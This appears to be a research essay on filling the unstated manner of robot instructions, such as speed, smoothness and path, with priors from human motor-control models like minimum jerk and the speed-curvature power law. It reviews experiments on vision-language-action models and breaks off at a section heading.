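# Using models of human movement to supply the unstated preferences in instructions to robots

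## What an instruction to a robot leaves out, and a proposal for filling the gap

People who instruct robots in ordinary language mostly name a result, such as putting the plate in the rack or bringing the coffee, and rarely describe the movement that should produce it. Their instructions usually leave out how fast and how smoothly the robot should move, and how close it should come to the person. Many current robots get these details from training data, the recorded movements from which they learned. One proposal is to use mathematical models of human movement instead. Researchers in motor control, the study of how the nervous system produces movement, have been building such models since at least the 1980s, and some are short enough to write on one line.

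Take a person at a table who says "bring me the coffee". A robot arm grips a full cup and has to carry it 0.4 m across the table to the person's open hand. The request fixes the object and the destination. It leaves at least six things open:

- The path. The cup could slide low and straight over the table, or rise in an arch over whatever stands in between.
- The duration. One second means an average speed of 0.4 m/s, four seconds a quarter of that.
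- The smoothness. The cup could gather speed and lose it gradually, or start and stop with a jolt.
- The tilt. Coffee one centimetre below the rim of a cup eight centimetres wide reaches the rim when the cup leans about 14 degrees, even if nothing sloshes.
- The distance from the person's face.
- The presentation: which way the handle points, and when the gripper lets go.

### Why people leave so much unsaid

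The standard explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats talk as a cooperative effort in which each party contributes what the shared purpose requires at that stage. His two maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the purpose requires and to be no more informative than that. He doubted the second, since saying too much may only waste time, but he noted that listeners can go wrong by looking for the point of the excess. For example, "bring me the coffee, and don't swing it at my face" would suggest to a human helper that the speaker thinks they are careless.

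Grice applied his maxims to joint action as well as talk. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. A partner should also make it clear what he is contributing and do it with "reasonable dispatch". So whoever brings the coffee is already expected to keep a reasonable pace, even if nobody says so. Grice gave no figure for reasonable dispatch, but a model of human movement might supply one.

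A short instruction works only if the listener can fill in what the speaker omits, and a robot arm lacks a person's lifetime of experience passing cups to people. Xu, Yang and colleagues make this point about household robots generally in *Inferring the Unspoken*. A robot told to "prepare an apple" has to decide unaided whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. People differ on such things, and they show their preferences far more through their actions than their words.

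Instructions also leave things out for reasons other than politeness and brevity. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives that designers give to AI systems with commercial contracts. Both are incomplete because the people who write them cannot foresee every circumstance, because drafting takes effort, and because some things are hard to describe unambiguously. Movement seems especially hard to describe. Few people could say what speed they want at each point between the table and their hand, though many would notice a wrong one. Law and custom supply implied terms in contracts, so a buyer of peas need not pay for rotten ones even if the contract never mentions rot. The proposal is to use models of human movement in a similar way, to supply what instructions to robots leave out.

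The philosopher John Searle argued that no speaker, however patient, can say everything an instruction assumes, and Recanati (2002) sets out the reasoning in *The limits of expressibility*. A customer who orders a steak assumes that it will not arrive encased in concrete. There are indefinitely many assumptions of this kind, and spelling one out introduces new words that rest on further assumptions. For example, "Carry it slowly" only helps a listener who knows what counts as slow for coffee, as opposed to a sofa.

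Searle also observed that someone who is told to cut the grass and stabs it with a knife has not obeyed. The way of acting is part of that order. A robot told to bring a cup of coffee has failed to do so if it spills the coffee on the way, but if it delivers a full cup with a lurch, it has obeyed badly. Roboticists express these two kinds of failure with different mathematical tools.

### Manner, and the terms for describing it

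*Manner* is how a robot carries out a task, including its path, speed, smoothness and caution, as distinct from the task's goal. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish What-level instructions ("put the carrot on the plate") from How-level ones ("grasp the carrot by its green end"). They treat an accurate How-level instruction as extra information that should raise the chance of success, or at least not lower it. Manner also matters when success is not in doubt. For example, ten different movements might all deliver the coffee, but the person would prefer some of them to others.

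That is closer to the definition in *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), where a preference constrains how a robot reaches a goal but does not change the goal. *LIBERO-PeRM* separates motion preferences, such as keeping away from one area of the table, from skill preferences, such as setting a mug down with its handle outward. A model of how hands travel is relevant to motion preferences but helps little with choices such as which way a handle should face, so part of the sixth item on the list above probably lies outside the proposal.

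An instruction can be complete by a reasonable standard and still not specify how the robot should do the task. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, study a different omission, missing task content. They break each manipulation into an action, an object and a destination, and score an instruction by the share of these it covers. "Bring me the coffee" covers all three, although the robot still has to work out which cup is meant and where the speaker is.

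A movement, or *trajectory*, has two parts. The *path* is the line through space, including, for a cup, the angle at which the gripper holds it at each point. The *timing* is when the cup reaches each point. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2018) represents the path as a sequence of arm positions and the timing as a matching sequence of time stamps, so that either can change while the other stays the same. The cup can follow the same 0.4 m line in one second, in four seconds, or in four seconds with a stop halfway. Engineers easily forget timing. For example, a prompt in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes an arm carrying a fragile coffee cup beside a person and lists features that might matter to people, such as the cup's tilt, its height above the table, and the distance to the person, a laptop or a fork. Every feature on the list concerns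 the path, and the list omits speed and smoothness.

A *cost function* is a formula that scores each possible movement, lower being better. Zhou and colleagues use this one when they model which timings look natural:

$$C = kT + \sum_i \lVert J_i \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the duration and $J_i$ is the jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, at step $i$. Low jerk means smooth motion. The weight $k$ sets how much duration counts relative to jerk. The best movement of the cup is brisk when $k$ is large, and slow and gentle when $k$ is small.

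A *prior* is a probability distribution over what a person wants, held before that person has given any evidence. A cost function can supply one by the rule

$$P(\text{movement}) \propto e^{-\lambda C}$$

so that cheaper movements are more probable. Suppose one way of carrying the cup costs 3 and another costs 4. With $\lambda = 1$ the cheaper one is about 2.7 times as probable. With $\lambda = 5$ it is about 148 times as probable, and the prior has become close to a fixed opinion. Zhou and colleagues use the rule for the timing that an observer expects of a robot. Reading the same distribution as a statement of what the person at the table *wants* is a further step, and most of the proposal's difficulty lies in it.

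The *default* is the movement the robot makes when the person specifies nothing else. Given a prior, the obvious default is the most probable movement. The prior also ranks the alternatives, so if the person adds "careful, it's hot", the robot can use that ranking to choose a sensible one.

A *hard constraint* is a limit that a movement may not break, however well it scores otherwise. "Never tilt the cup past 14 degrees" could be one, and "never pass within 30 cm of the face" another. If closeness to the face were only a term in the cost function, a large enough saving in time could outweigh it. People leave constraints unstated as readily as preferences. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over the vase in its way. The designer should have asked for the task "subject to common-sense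 constraints".

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a related way to recover preferences that people forget to state. A robot infers them from the state of the room it finds. If people have been walking about and a vase is still whole, they presumably care about the vase. This method suits side effects much better than it suits the manner of a movement, because a cup ends up in the same place whether it was carried smoothly or in jerks. Evidence about manner has to come from watching movements or asking people about them.

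### Moving, judging and wanting

Watching and asking can answer three different questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Researchers study how people move by recording them as they carry cups and fitting formulas to the recordings. To learn which movements observers call natural, they collect ratings. *Naturalness* is an observer's judgement that a movement looks like one a living agent would make, or that it looks unforced. To learn what a person wants from a robot, researchers need data on the person's choices or measures of *acceptability*, the person's willingness to have a robot move in a given way near them or on their behalf.

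How a person moves, what robot motion looks natural to them, and how they want a robot to move may be the same, but they don't have to be. For example, someone could carry coffee to a friend in one second, agree that a robot doing the same looks natural, and still want the robot to take three seconds.

Chan, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Validation and Comparison of Reaching Motion Models for Unconstrained Handovers*, recorded people handing objects to each other and fitted three mathematical models to their reaches, hoping to guide the design of humanlike robot handovers. They had noticed that experimenters had already tried one of these models on robots and asked people what they thought of the result, but nobody had separately verified that people move that way when handing things over.

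### The argument

With the three questions kept apart, the proposal is an argument with five premises:

1. Manner matters to people, and they seldom state it.
2. Human movement is regular enough for a few cost functions to describe it.
3. Observers judge movement that follows those regularities natural.
4. People want from a robot what they judge natural.
5. Such movement stays safe when a robot's body makes it.

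When an instruction doesn't say how to do a task, a robot should take its prior over ways of doing it from models of human movement, and start from the default that prior gives.

Premise 1 claims that people seldom state the manner of a movement and that manner matters to them. Researchers can test the first claim by collecting instructions and counting how many mention manner. They could use Xu and Wu's procedure, in which participants watch a demonstration and write down what they would tell another person to do. Counting cannot test the second claim, because people who don't care about speed would also leave it out. To test that claim, an experimenter has to keep the outcome fixed (same cup, still full, same hand) and see whether people's ratings or choices change with the movement.

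The hope behind premise 2 comes from an old observation, which Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) describe in *Embodied sensorimotor control*. There are infinitely many ways to reach for a cup of coffee, yet people's reaches are strikingly similar from one attempt to the next and from one person to another. A cost function has to do more than fit those reaches. In *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) point out that if such a function is the underlying cause of behaviour, it should predict new behaviour too. A formula fitted to empty-handed reaching should therefore make some correct predictions about carrying a full cup. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, note that researchers had proposed many cost functions and that most of them agreed with the data.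 Telling them apart requires tasks for which their predictions differ. This matters less to a roboticist than to a neuroscientist, because if two formulas prescribe nearly the same trajectory for the cup, it hardly matters to the robot which one the brain uses.

Testing premise 3 requires controlled comparisons. Observers should see pairs of movements with the same endpoints and duration, one that follows the regularity and one that breaks it, without knowing which is which. A robot arm should perform the movements, because judgments of a moving dot or an animated person may not apply to robots.

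The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest to assume without noticing. Testing it requires the same people to say how natural each movement looks and which one they would prefer, preferably as the cup moves towards their own hand rather than on video. If "natural" means *humanlike* in the experiments behind premise 3 but *unforced* in those behind premise 4, the two premises do not connect, however good the data are. A default only has to be better than what the robot would otherwise do, even if it isn't what people want most, so the comparison should include the robot's existing movement.

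Xu and colleagues criticize present systems for settling unstated choices with generic priors, without evidence about the particular person. A model of human movement is also a generic prior. At best it gives a good first guess about a stranger, and its averages may hide a lot of variation between people.

Premise 5 has to be tested with physical measurements of the particular robot, not opinions. These include how hard its arm would hit a forearm at a given speed, how far the arm travels after a stop command, and how much coffee spills from the cup. A robot arm can trace a human trajectory exactly and still differ from a human arm in mass, stiffness and reaction time.

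The proposal depends on some of these premises more than others. If no small set of formulas describes human movement, engineers could still copy recordings of people, losing only the compactness of the models. If humanlike movement is sometimes unsafe on a robot, hard constraints could rule out the unsafe movements, perhaps making the robot move less naturally. But if people do not want robots to move in the ways they judge natural, more accurate models of human movement will not help.

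## What robots do now when the manner is not stated

When an instruction doesn't say how to move, a robot that learns by imitation takes its manner from the people who operated a robot by remote control to record the training data. A prior built from models of human movement would have to replace or adjust the habits learned from those people, so it matters how the robot learns them and whether a user can override them by asking.

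### How the demonstrators' manner gets into the network

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot motion. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how engineers usually train one:

1. They start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text. It can match the word "cup" to a cup in a picture, but it has never moved an arm.
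2. People teleoperate robots through many tasks. Each recording holds the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the commands that moved it. An annotator adds a short instruction, such as "clean up the kitchen".
3. Training adjusts the network until, given the images, joint positions and instruction at some moment, it outputs roughly the commands that came next in the recording. It predicts a short run of them at once, an *action chunk*.
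4. At run time the robot carries out part of a chunk and takes new images, and the network predicts the next chunk.

Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *TempoVLA*, write the third step as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,A)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(o), A)\right]$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, including the instruction, $A$ is the recorded chunk, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's output $\pi_\theta(o)$ is from $A$. No term represents the preferences of the person giving the instruction.

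The network learns speed from the size of the commands in its demonstrations. A command is often a small displacement that the robot completes in a fixed time, say a fifteenth of a second. An operator who takes four seconds to carry the coffee 0.4 m produces 60 commands of about 7 mm each, while one who takes one second produces 15 commands of about 27 mm. If the network trains on the slower operator, it learns to produce 7 mm commands, and a 27 mm command counts as an error. Jing and colleagues write that today's models "silently inherit" their speed from the demonstrations. They discuss only speed, but the formula treats the height of the path, the pauses and the distance from bystanders in the same way.

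Operators also differ, and Ai and colleagues warn that naive training on mixed recordings averages their strategies. They therefore label each recording with its length (to the nearest 500 time steps), a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. At run time, an engineer can prompt the robot for a fast, high-quality, mistake-free performance. Making speed a setting is an improvement, but someone still has to choose the value. They list no labels for smoothness or distance from a person.

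### How much of the pace the task needs

Operators often seem to go slowly for reasons other than the demands of the task, so the pace a robot inherits from them may not be a sensible one. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, point out that moving a robot through a teleoperation interface is slower than moving a gripper by hand, and that novices hesitate where experienced operators do not. According to Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *RePace*, even experienced operators may move cautiously to avoid mistakes, and a robot can learn that caution even for open space, where it has nothing to hit.

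Moon and colleagues recorded people doing tasks with a handheld gripper and trained a network to predict how fast a person using it would move along a given path. They used its predictions to change the timing of robot recordings without changing the paths. For a test on a real robot, they instead retimed handheld recordings to match the pace of the shortest quarter of those recordings. The robot trained on the retimed recordings stacked cups in 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 for the default version. Each version succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, so the extra time was evidently unnecessary. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) describes a similar transfer of human tempo to robots, on one task with rope and one with blocks.

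But some of the slowness serves a purpose. In RePace, a language model decides how much to speed up each part of a recording. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this cut the length of successful runs by 36.4%, but the success rate fell from 97.45% to 92.45%. Doubling the speed everywhere lowered the success rate to 84.55%. So the operators' timing partly reflects where precision matters and partly reflects how awkward the equipment is.

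Jing and colleagues trained one network on recordings retimed to several speeds, with the desired speed written into the instruction. In simulation, it succeeded most often at 1.25 times the recorded pace, 97.4% of the time compared with 96.9% at the original pace. They attribute this to slack in the recordings, but a difference of half a percentage point is weak evidence, and the cup-stacking result is more convincing. On a real arm, GPT-4o chose the speed from camera images as the robot worked. This version succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 88% at the recorded pace, and was about 1.2 times as fast.

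These experiments all measure how often the robot succeeds and how long it takes. They show that inherited timing is often wasteful, but they don't show that a person waiting for coffee would want the faster robot.

### Asking for a manner in words

A poor default would matter less if users could tell a robot how to move, but the instructions in robot datasets give a network little practice at following such requests. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) studied 27,271 recordings with free-form instructions and measured how well a classifier could guess the instruction's verb. The first and last camera images added 0.282 bits of information about the verb beyond what the movement gave, while the movement added only 0.059 bits beyond what the images gave. So verbs such as "fold" and "put" mostly specify what should change, and only to a small extent how. This fits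 the claim that people seldom state manner, although the annotators were describing recordings rather than asking for something to be done, and the analysis covers verbs but not adverbs. Many systems also compress movements into discrete symbols before training, and the team found that the usual compression methods lose some of the already limited information connecting verbs to movements.

Park and colleagues tested directly whether How-level instructions, the kind that say how to do a task, have any effect. They ran three general-purpose vision-language-action models on simulated pick-and-place tasks and collected 390 failed attempts. For each failure, a commercial vision-language model watched the video and wrote a correction of one or two sentences, for example that the gripper should move further right before closing. The team checked 50 corrections from across their experiments by hand,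 and 44 identified the real cause. They then reran every failed attempt from the same starting state in three ways:

| What the rerun changed | Failed attempts rescued |
|---|---|
| A new random seed and no correction | 28.2% |
| The correction, added to the instruction | 12.8% |
| The correction reversed (left for right, before for after) | 11.8% |

Corrections worked hardly better than reversed corrections, and both did much worse than a plain retry. A robot that used the advice should have done best with the correction and worst with its reverse. The comparison with a plain retry is slightly unfair, because the corrected runs kept the random seed that had already led to failure. A further test gave the corrections a new seed and pooled five models, two of them designed to follow instructions better. Corrections rescued 10.8% of failed runs, and plain retries rescued 20.9%. A neutral sentence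 urging the robot to succeed rescued 19.7%, even with the old seed, which suggests that the content of the corrections did the damage rather than the extra words.

Park and colleagues suspected that the problem came from how the training data was labelled. In standard datasets a single instruction covers a whole recording, so "put the carrot on the plate" accompanies the approach, the grasp and the carrying. A network can use such a sentence only to identify the task and take everything else from the images. To test this, they kept the recorded movements and changed only the words. A language model wrote a sentence describing the motion in each segment, and the team retrained five models with the resulting 272,662 sentences. They then compared the gripper's path under each correction with its path under the opposite correction. The retrained models moved in the direction the words specified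 in about 84% of cases. Models given the same extra training on the original instructions did so in about 53%, where chance is about 50%.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants robots to take instructions about manner, because the data already contained the movements needed for learning. But the test scored only left, right, up and down, not timing. The prompt for the new sentences also told the language model not to mention spilling, breaking or gentleness unless the existing annotations did, so the retraining probably taught very little about care. Following directions also didn't reliably lead to more successes.

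One reason may be that a robot can often complete standard tasks by looking at the scene and ignoring the words. Park and colleagues therefore built SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark in which only the instruction contains the information needed for success. In one task, a barrier invisible to the camera blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction gives the open side. In two others, the instruction specifies which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. None of the 15 models followed these instructions reliably. In the barrier task, every run that got the carrot onto the plate did so by passing over the barrier. In the other two, the retrained models complied in 35% and 44% of successful runs, no better than chance. They had learned little beyond the kind of instruction in their new training sentences, about 84% of which mentioned a direction of motion and fewer than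 1 in 400 a side to approach from.

So a request like "bring the coffee round the laptop, not over it" would probably have little effect on these models. But the models are fairly small, and the tests covered one simulated arm. Park and colleagues did not test π0.7, whose training included much richer descriptions of how to act.

### "Quickly" and "slowly"

Speed is easier to control than the path, because an engineer can scale the commands after the network has produced them. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) do this in *TempoBridge* with an existing model, π0.5, without changing its weights.

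The network represents each word of an instruction as a list of 2,048 numbers. The team put "quickly" in front of 30 instructions and averaged the 30 resulting lists for that word into a prototype for *fast*. They made a prototype for *slow* in the same way, using "slowly". The system compares each word of a new instruction with both prototypes. A word counts as fast if it is close enough to the fast prototype and closer to it than to the slow one. The system multiplies the commanded displacements by 1.3 for fast and 0.7 for slow. For instructions such as "quickly pick up the object, then slowly place it", a second small network estimates when the first part has ended.

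The main measure, tempo success, is how often the motion meant to be fast was faster than the motion meant to be slow, among runs that completed the task. Across 40 simulated tasks, unmodified π0.5 scored 52.6%, close to chance. TempoBridge raised this to 89.7%, while task completion fell only slightly, from 93.6% to 92.9%. The unmodified network evidently already distinguished the two words, but the distinction had almost no effect on how the arm moved.

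TempoBridge also recognised "rapidly" 98.3% of the time without any training on the word, but it recognised "carefully" only 57.9% of the time. This is a serious gap for household use, where people are likely to say "careful, it's hot". Recognising the word more often would not fully solve the problem, because carrying coffee carefully also means keeping the cup level and away from the face, and a cup that moves slowly can still tilt.

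When an instruction has no tempo word, the speed multiplier is 1.0 and the robot performs the inherited movement unchanged. The system correctly found no tempo word in 38 of 40 ordinary instructions. When the user does specify a tempo, the system multiplies the inherited speed by 1.3 for "quickly" and 0.7 for "slowly". If the robot's learned default is to carry the coffee in four seconds, "quickly" gives about 3.1 seconds and "slowly" about 5.7. The team chose these round values to test whether the words could change the speed at all. To set the right speed for carrying a cup of coffee "quickly", the robot would need an independent estimate of the normal speed.

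### Learning unstated preferences from behaviour

A robot could also work out what people want by watching them. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark for this, Preference-based Planning, with 290 preferences that a simulated user might have. Of these, 135 concern choices such as where to store food, 80 concern the order of tasks, and 75 are at the *action level*, such as how full to fill a cup. A model receives three recordings of past behaviour, then a vague instruction in a new scene. Its error is the number of actions someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its plan into the correct one.

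For storage-type preferences, where a correct plan averages about 16 actions, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 8.7 errors when it planned straight from the recordings. It averaged 4.3 when it first put the user's preference into words, and 0.16 when the researchers told it the preference, so most of the difficulty was in working out the preference. Preferences about order were harder. Even when the model knew the preference, it made about 10 errors in plans of 36 actions.

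A default based on what people generally prefer can be very useful for one kind of choice and nearly useless for another. GPT-5.5 named the right storage-type preference 92% of the time with the recordings and 82% of the time using common sense alone. For preferences about order, its accuracy fell from 78% with the recordings to 19% without them. The researchers wrote the list of preferences themselves, so these figures don't show how much real households agree.

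The main experiments leave out all 75 action-level preferences, so they don't show which kind of preference manner resembles. Xu and colleagues considered the other two levels a sharper test of what they were studying. Most of their action-level examples describe results, such as a half-full cup or a soft-boiled egg, rather than manner, though washing a wineglass carefully is an exception. The plans consist of commands such as "pick" and "place" with no setting for speed or smoothness, so a plan could score perfectly even if the robot slammed a cup down.

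### The prior that is already there

For a given scene and instruction, a trained vision-language-action model gives some movements a higher probability than others. When the instruction doesn't state the manner, that distribution acts as a prior over manner, even if no one intended it to. An engineer who distrusts models of human movement because they assume too much about people is therefore still relying on assumptions, which few people have examined.

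The inherited prior describes how operators drove robots while recording training data, not how people move their own arms, what looks natural to them, or what they want a robot to do for them. Its big advantage is that it comes from movements that mostly worked on a real robot, including slowing down where precision mattered. A movement model that ignored this would probably drop more objects.

The retiming by Moon and colleagues suggests how a replacement could work. It keeps the operator's path, bases the pace on how people move their own arms, and slows down wherever the robot cannot keep up. Their prior is a neural network trained on recordings, but a formula could be used instead.

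Inherited movement is often slow, so a humanlike alternative might win a comparison just by being faster. A fair test should therefore include the inherited movement sped up to match. Moon and colleagues did this in simulation. At 2.4 times the original speed, their version succeeded more often than uniform acceleration, with 52% less jerk. To support the proposal, researchers would have to run the same comparison and ask people which movement they prefer. None of the experiments above included that question, so the other half of the first premise, that manner matters to people, has yet to be shown.

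## Smoothness: the minimum-jerk model and the slowing of the hand in bends

Two short formulas with a long history in motor control could replace a neural network as the prior over movements. The *minimum-jerk model* describes how a hand speeds up and slows down between two points, and the *speed-curvature power law* describes how it slows in a bend. Both specify how smoothly to carry the coffee, but not how long the trip should take.

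### The smoothest way to cover a distance

Neville Hogan proposed the minimum-jerk model in the early 1980s, and Tamar Flash and Hogan published the best-known version in 1985. Their idea was that people move as smoothly as they can. Take all the movements that cover a distance $D$ in a given time $T$, starting and ending at rest with zero acceleration. The model selects the one with the smallest value of

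$$C = \int_0^T \left(\frac{d^3x}{dt^3}\right)^2 dt$$

Here $x$ is position, so the third derivative is the jerk. Squaring it penalizes one violent jolt more than several mild ones that add up to the same size.

The answer turns out to be a fifth-degree polynomial, for the following reason:

1. Suppose $x(t)$ is the best movement. Add a small wobble $\varepsilon h(t)$ that leaves the position, speed and acceleration at both ends unchanged.
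2. To first order, the cost changes by $2\varepsilon\int x'''h'''\,dt$. Integrating by parts three times turns this into $-2\varepsilon\int x^{(6)}h\,dt$, where $x^{(6)}$ is the sixth derivative.
3. If $x$ really is the best movement, no wobble can lower the cost, so this integral must be zero for every possible $h$. That requires $x^{(6)} = 0$ throughout.
4. A function whose sixth derivative is zero is a polynomial of degree five or less. It has six coefficients, and the six conditions at the ends (position, speed and acceleration at each) determine them.

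Let $s = t/T$ be the fraction of the time that has passed. The conditions at the start leave only the terms in $s^3$, $s^4$ and $s^5$. Call their coefficients $Da$, $Db$ and $Dc$. The cup must arrive, so $a+b+c=1$. It must have no speed left, so $3a+4b+5c=0$, and no acceleration, so $6a+12b+20c=0$. The solution is

$$x(t) = D\,(10s^3 - 15s^4 + 6s^5)$$

For the cup, $D$ is 0.4 m. If $T$ is one second, the cup moves only about 3 mm in the first tenth of a second. A graph of its speed is a symmetric bell that peaks exactly halfway through the movement. Differentiating the formula gives a peak speed of $1.875D/T$ and a peak acceleration of $5.77D/T^2$. The integrated squared jerk is $720D^2/T^5$.

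| Duration | Peak speed | Peak acceleration | Integrated squared jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.75 m/s | 2.3 m/s² | 115 m²/s⁵ |
| 2 s | 0.38 m/s | 0.58 m/s² | 3.6 m²/s⁵ |
| 4 s | 0.19 m/s | 0.14 m/s² | 0.11 m²/s⁵ |

Industrial robots commonly use a *trapezoidal* speed profile instead. The arm accelerates at a constant rate, cruises, and then brakes at a constant rate. If each phase takes a third of a second, the cup cruises at 0.6 m/s and accelerates at 1.8 m/s². Both figures are lower than the minimum-jerk peaks, so the trapezoidal movement is gentler by those two measures. But its acceleration jumps between zero and its full value at each corner of the trapezoid, where the jerk in the ideal profile is infinite. Real motors smooth out the jump, but a sudden change in acceleration is still likely to set the coffee rocking.

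### The missing duration

The last column of the table shows the main problem with using the model as a prior. Integrated squared jerk always falls as a movement takes longer, and doubling the duration divides it by 32. A robot that chose its own duration to minimise jerk would always favour a slower movement and so never deliver the coffee.

This also spoils comparisons between movements of different durations. If the cup stops halfway and then sets off again, a one-second movement scores 16 times as high as a smooth one, which seems a sensible penalty. But a four-second movement with the same stop scores only 1.8, compared with 115 for the smooth one-second movement. A prior that makes lower-scoring movements more probable would therefore strongly favour a slow carry with a pointless stop in it. Multiplying each score by $T^5/D^2$ fixes the comparison, since every minimum-jerk movement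 then scores 720 and every movement with a halfway stop scores 11,520, but the prior then no longer favours any duration over another.

So the model gives the shape of a movement but not its duration, which researchers have to get elsewhere. Calvert, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories*, note that people typically hand something over in about 1.2 seconds. Their robot arm needed four seconds because of limits on its joint speeds, and the same polynomial worked for that duration too. The cost function of Zhou and colleagues, which also penalizes time, has a finite best duration, but someone must first decide how large the penalty should be, and deciding that well requires a theory of what sets people's pace.

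The one-second and two-second movements are both minimum-jerk movements, but the choice between them matters a great deal for a full cup. A steady acceleration of 2.3 m/s² tilts the surface of a liquid by about 13 degrees, even if the cup stays upright. The coffee described earlier reaches the rim at about 14 degrees, so the one-second movement leaves almost no margin before the coffee starts to slosh. The two-second movement tilts the surface by about 3 degrees.

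Because the minimum-jerk model treats the shape of a movement and its duration separately, a robot told to move "slowly" can increase the duration $T$ and keep the same bell-shaped speed profile.

### How closely people follow the model

Fischer, Fleig and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction*, tested the model on 7,732 mouse movements by 12 people, averaged by person, task and direction. It matched the first quick movement towards the target very well. When the target is small, though, people follow that movement with small corrections, which the model doesn't account for. If it has to cover the corrections too, it predicts a slow glide that reaches the target only at the last moment, unlike the recorded movements. Flash and Hogan had worked from an experiment without such corrections. The mouse data also show that duration can't be a universal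 constant, since one participant averaged 1.7 seconds per movement and the others averaged 0.95.

A robot that can locate its target accurately may not need to copy people's corrections, but it still has to adjust when a person reaches out to meet the cup. The basic model doesn't allow this because it fixes the whole movement in advance. Engineers can solve the problem by calculating a new polynomial from the cup's present position, speed and acceleration whenever the person's hand moves. Fischer and colleagues mention an early model of human reaching that works in much this way.

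People also move less smoothly than the model predicts. Hirose, Nishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated jerk as an indicator of affinity for artificial agent kinematics*, recorded 21 people pinching a small eraser. The average size of the jerk was about two and a half times that of a minimum-jerk movement. The comparison is rough because the researchers calculated the minimum from the distance and duration of a robot hand's movement, and one participant had less jerk than that minimum. Still, recordings of people are unlikely to match the polynomial exactly.

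The model seems to extend beyond one arm. Mielke, Townsend and colleagues (2020), in *Human-robot co-manipulation of extended objects*, had 21 pairs of people carry a long board and found that its motion resembled minimum-jerk trajectories. Pairs that finished sooner tended to match the model more closely. But they also cite earlier work on tasks that the model fit badly, including some in which the partners had to walk. The evidence is best for short reaches with nothing in the way, such as passing a cup across a clear table.

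### Straight paths and curved handovers

Minimum jerk implies a straight path, because at any moment the cup has covered the same fraction of its journey forwards, sideways and upwards. This happens because the total squared jerk is the sum of the squared jerk in the three coordinates, so each coordinate follows the same polynomial.

People handing things to each other don't move in straight lines, and Calvert and colleagues describe two models that allow for this. The *decoupled minimum-jerk model* separates height from movement across the table and gives each its own duration. Suppose the person's hand is 10 cm higher than the cup's starting point, and the cup takes a second to cross the table but only half a second to rise. After a quarter of a second it has risen 5 cm and moved across by 4 cm. After half a second it is at full height but only halfway across. The path climbs steeply and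 then levels off. It cannot arch over anything taller than the end point, because neither movement overshoots. The model also requires choosing two durations instead of one.

The *elliptical model* moves the cup along an arc of an ellipse in a tilted plane, and a separate S-shaped curve sets how far along the arc the cup should be at each moment. Chan and colleagues, whose handover recordings came up earlier, found this model closer to what people do than the minimum-jerk versions. This is partly to be expected, because the ellipse has more adjustable parameters. To prepare the ellipse for their robot, Calvert and colleagues averaged 76 of 1,195 reaches, choosing right-handed ones that an ellipse fitted well. Their ellipse is therefore typical of the reaches that suited the model and may not be typical of handovers in general.

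Another drawback of the ellipse for the proposal is that it has no cost function, so it gives the robot a default path but no way to rank the alternatives if a laptop is in the way.

### Slowing down in bends

A robot that has to carry the cup round a laptop needs a curved path whatever people do in open space, and it has to decide how fast to take the curve. Alfred Binet and Jules Courtier reported in 1893 that people take longer to draw a tight arc than a shallow one of the same length. In 1983 Lacquaniti, Terzuolo and Viviani turned this kind of observation into a formula:

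$$v = K r^{1/3}$$

Here $v$ is the speed along the path and $r$ is the *radius of curvature*, the radius of the circle that best fits the path at that point. $K$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The law has two names, which causes some confusion. *Complex Upper-Limb Movements Are Generated by Combining Motor Primitives* gives both forms. The "one-third" is the exponent in the formula above. The "two-thirds" appears when researchers measure how quickly the direction of travel turns, which is $v/r$. Dividing the formula by $r$ gives

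$$\frac{v}{r} = K r^{-2/3} = K\kappa^{2/3}$$

where $\kappa = 1/r$ is the *curvature*. It is the same law with a different quantity on the left.

Suppose the cup goes round an ellipse with half-axes of 0.2 m and 0.1 m. The radius of curvature is $0.2^2/0.1 = 0.4$ m on the flat sides and $0.1^2/0.2 = 0.05$ m at the tight ends, an eightfold difference. Speed varies with the cube root of the radius, so the cup should move twice as fast along the sides as round the ends. If a circuit takes four seconds, the speeds are about 0.31 and 0.16 m/s.

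This is useful for coffee because the sideways acceleration in a bend is $v^2/r$. At a constant speed it would be eight times as large at the ends as on the sides, but under the law it is only twice as large.

The formula fails on a straight line, where the radius is infinite and the predicted speed is too. *Tracing curves in the plane* therefore applies the law only where the curvature exceeds a critical value. Below that value people trace at a nearly constant speed, which a robot could treat as a cap. The researchers estimated the critical curvature and this speed for each of ten people, who traced a figure of eight by pushing a robot with its motors off.

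The constant $K$ sets the overall speed, as $T$ does in the minimum-jerk model. Doubling $K$ makes the whole movement twice as fast and leaves the pattern of slowing unchanged, so this law doesn't determine how fast to move either.

### How widely the law holds

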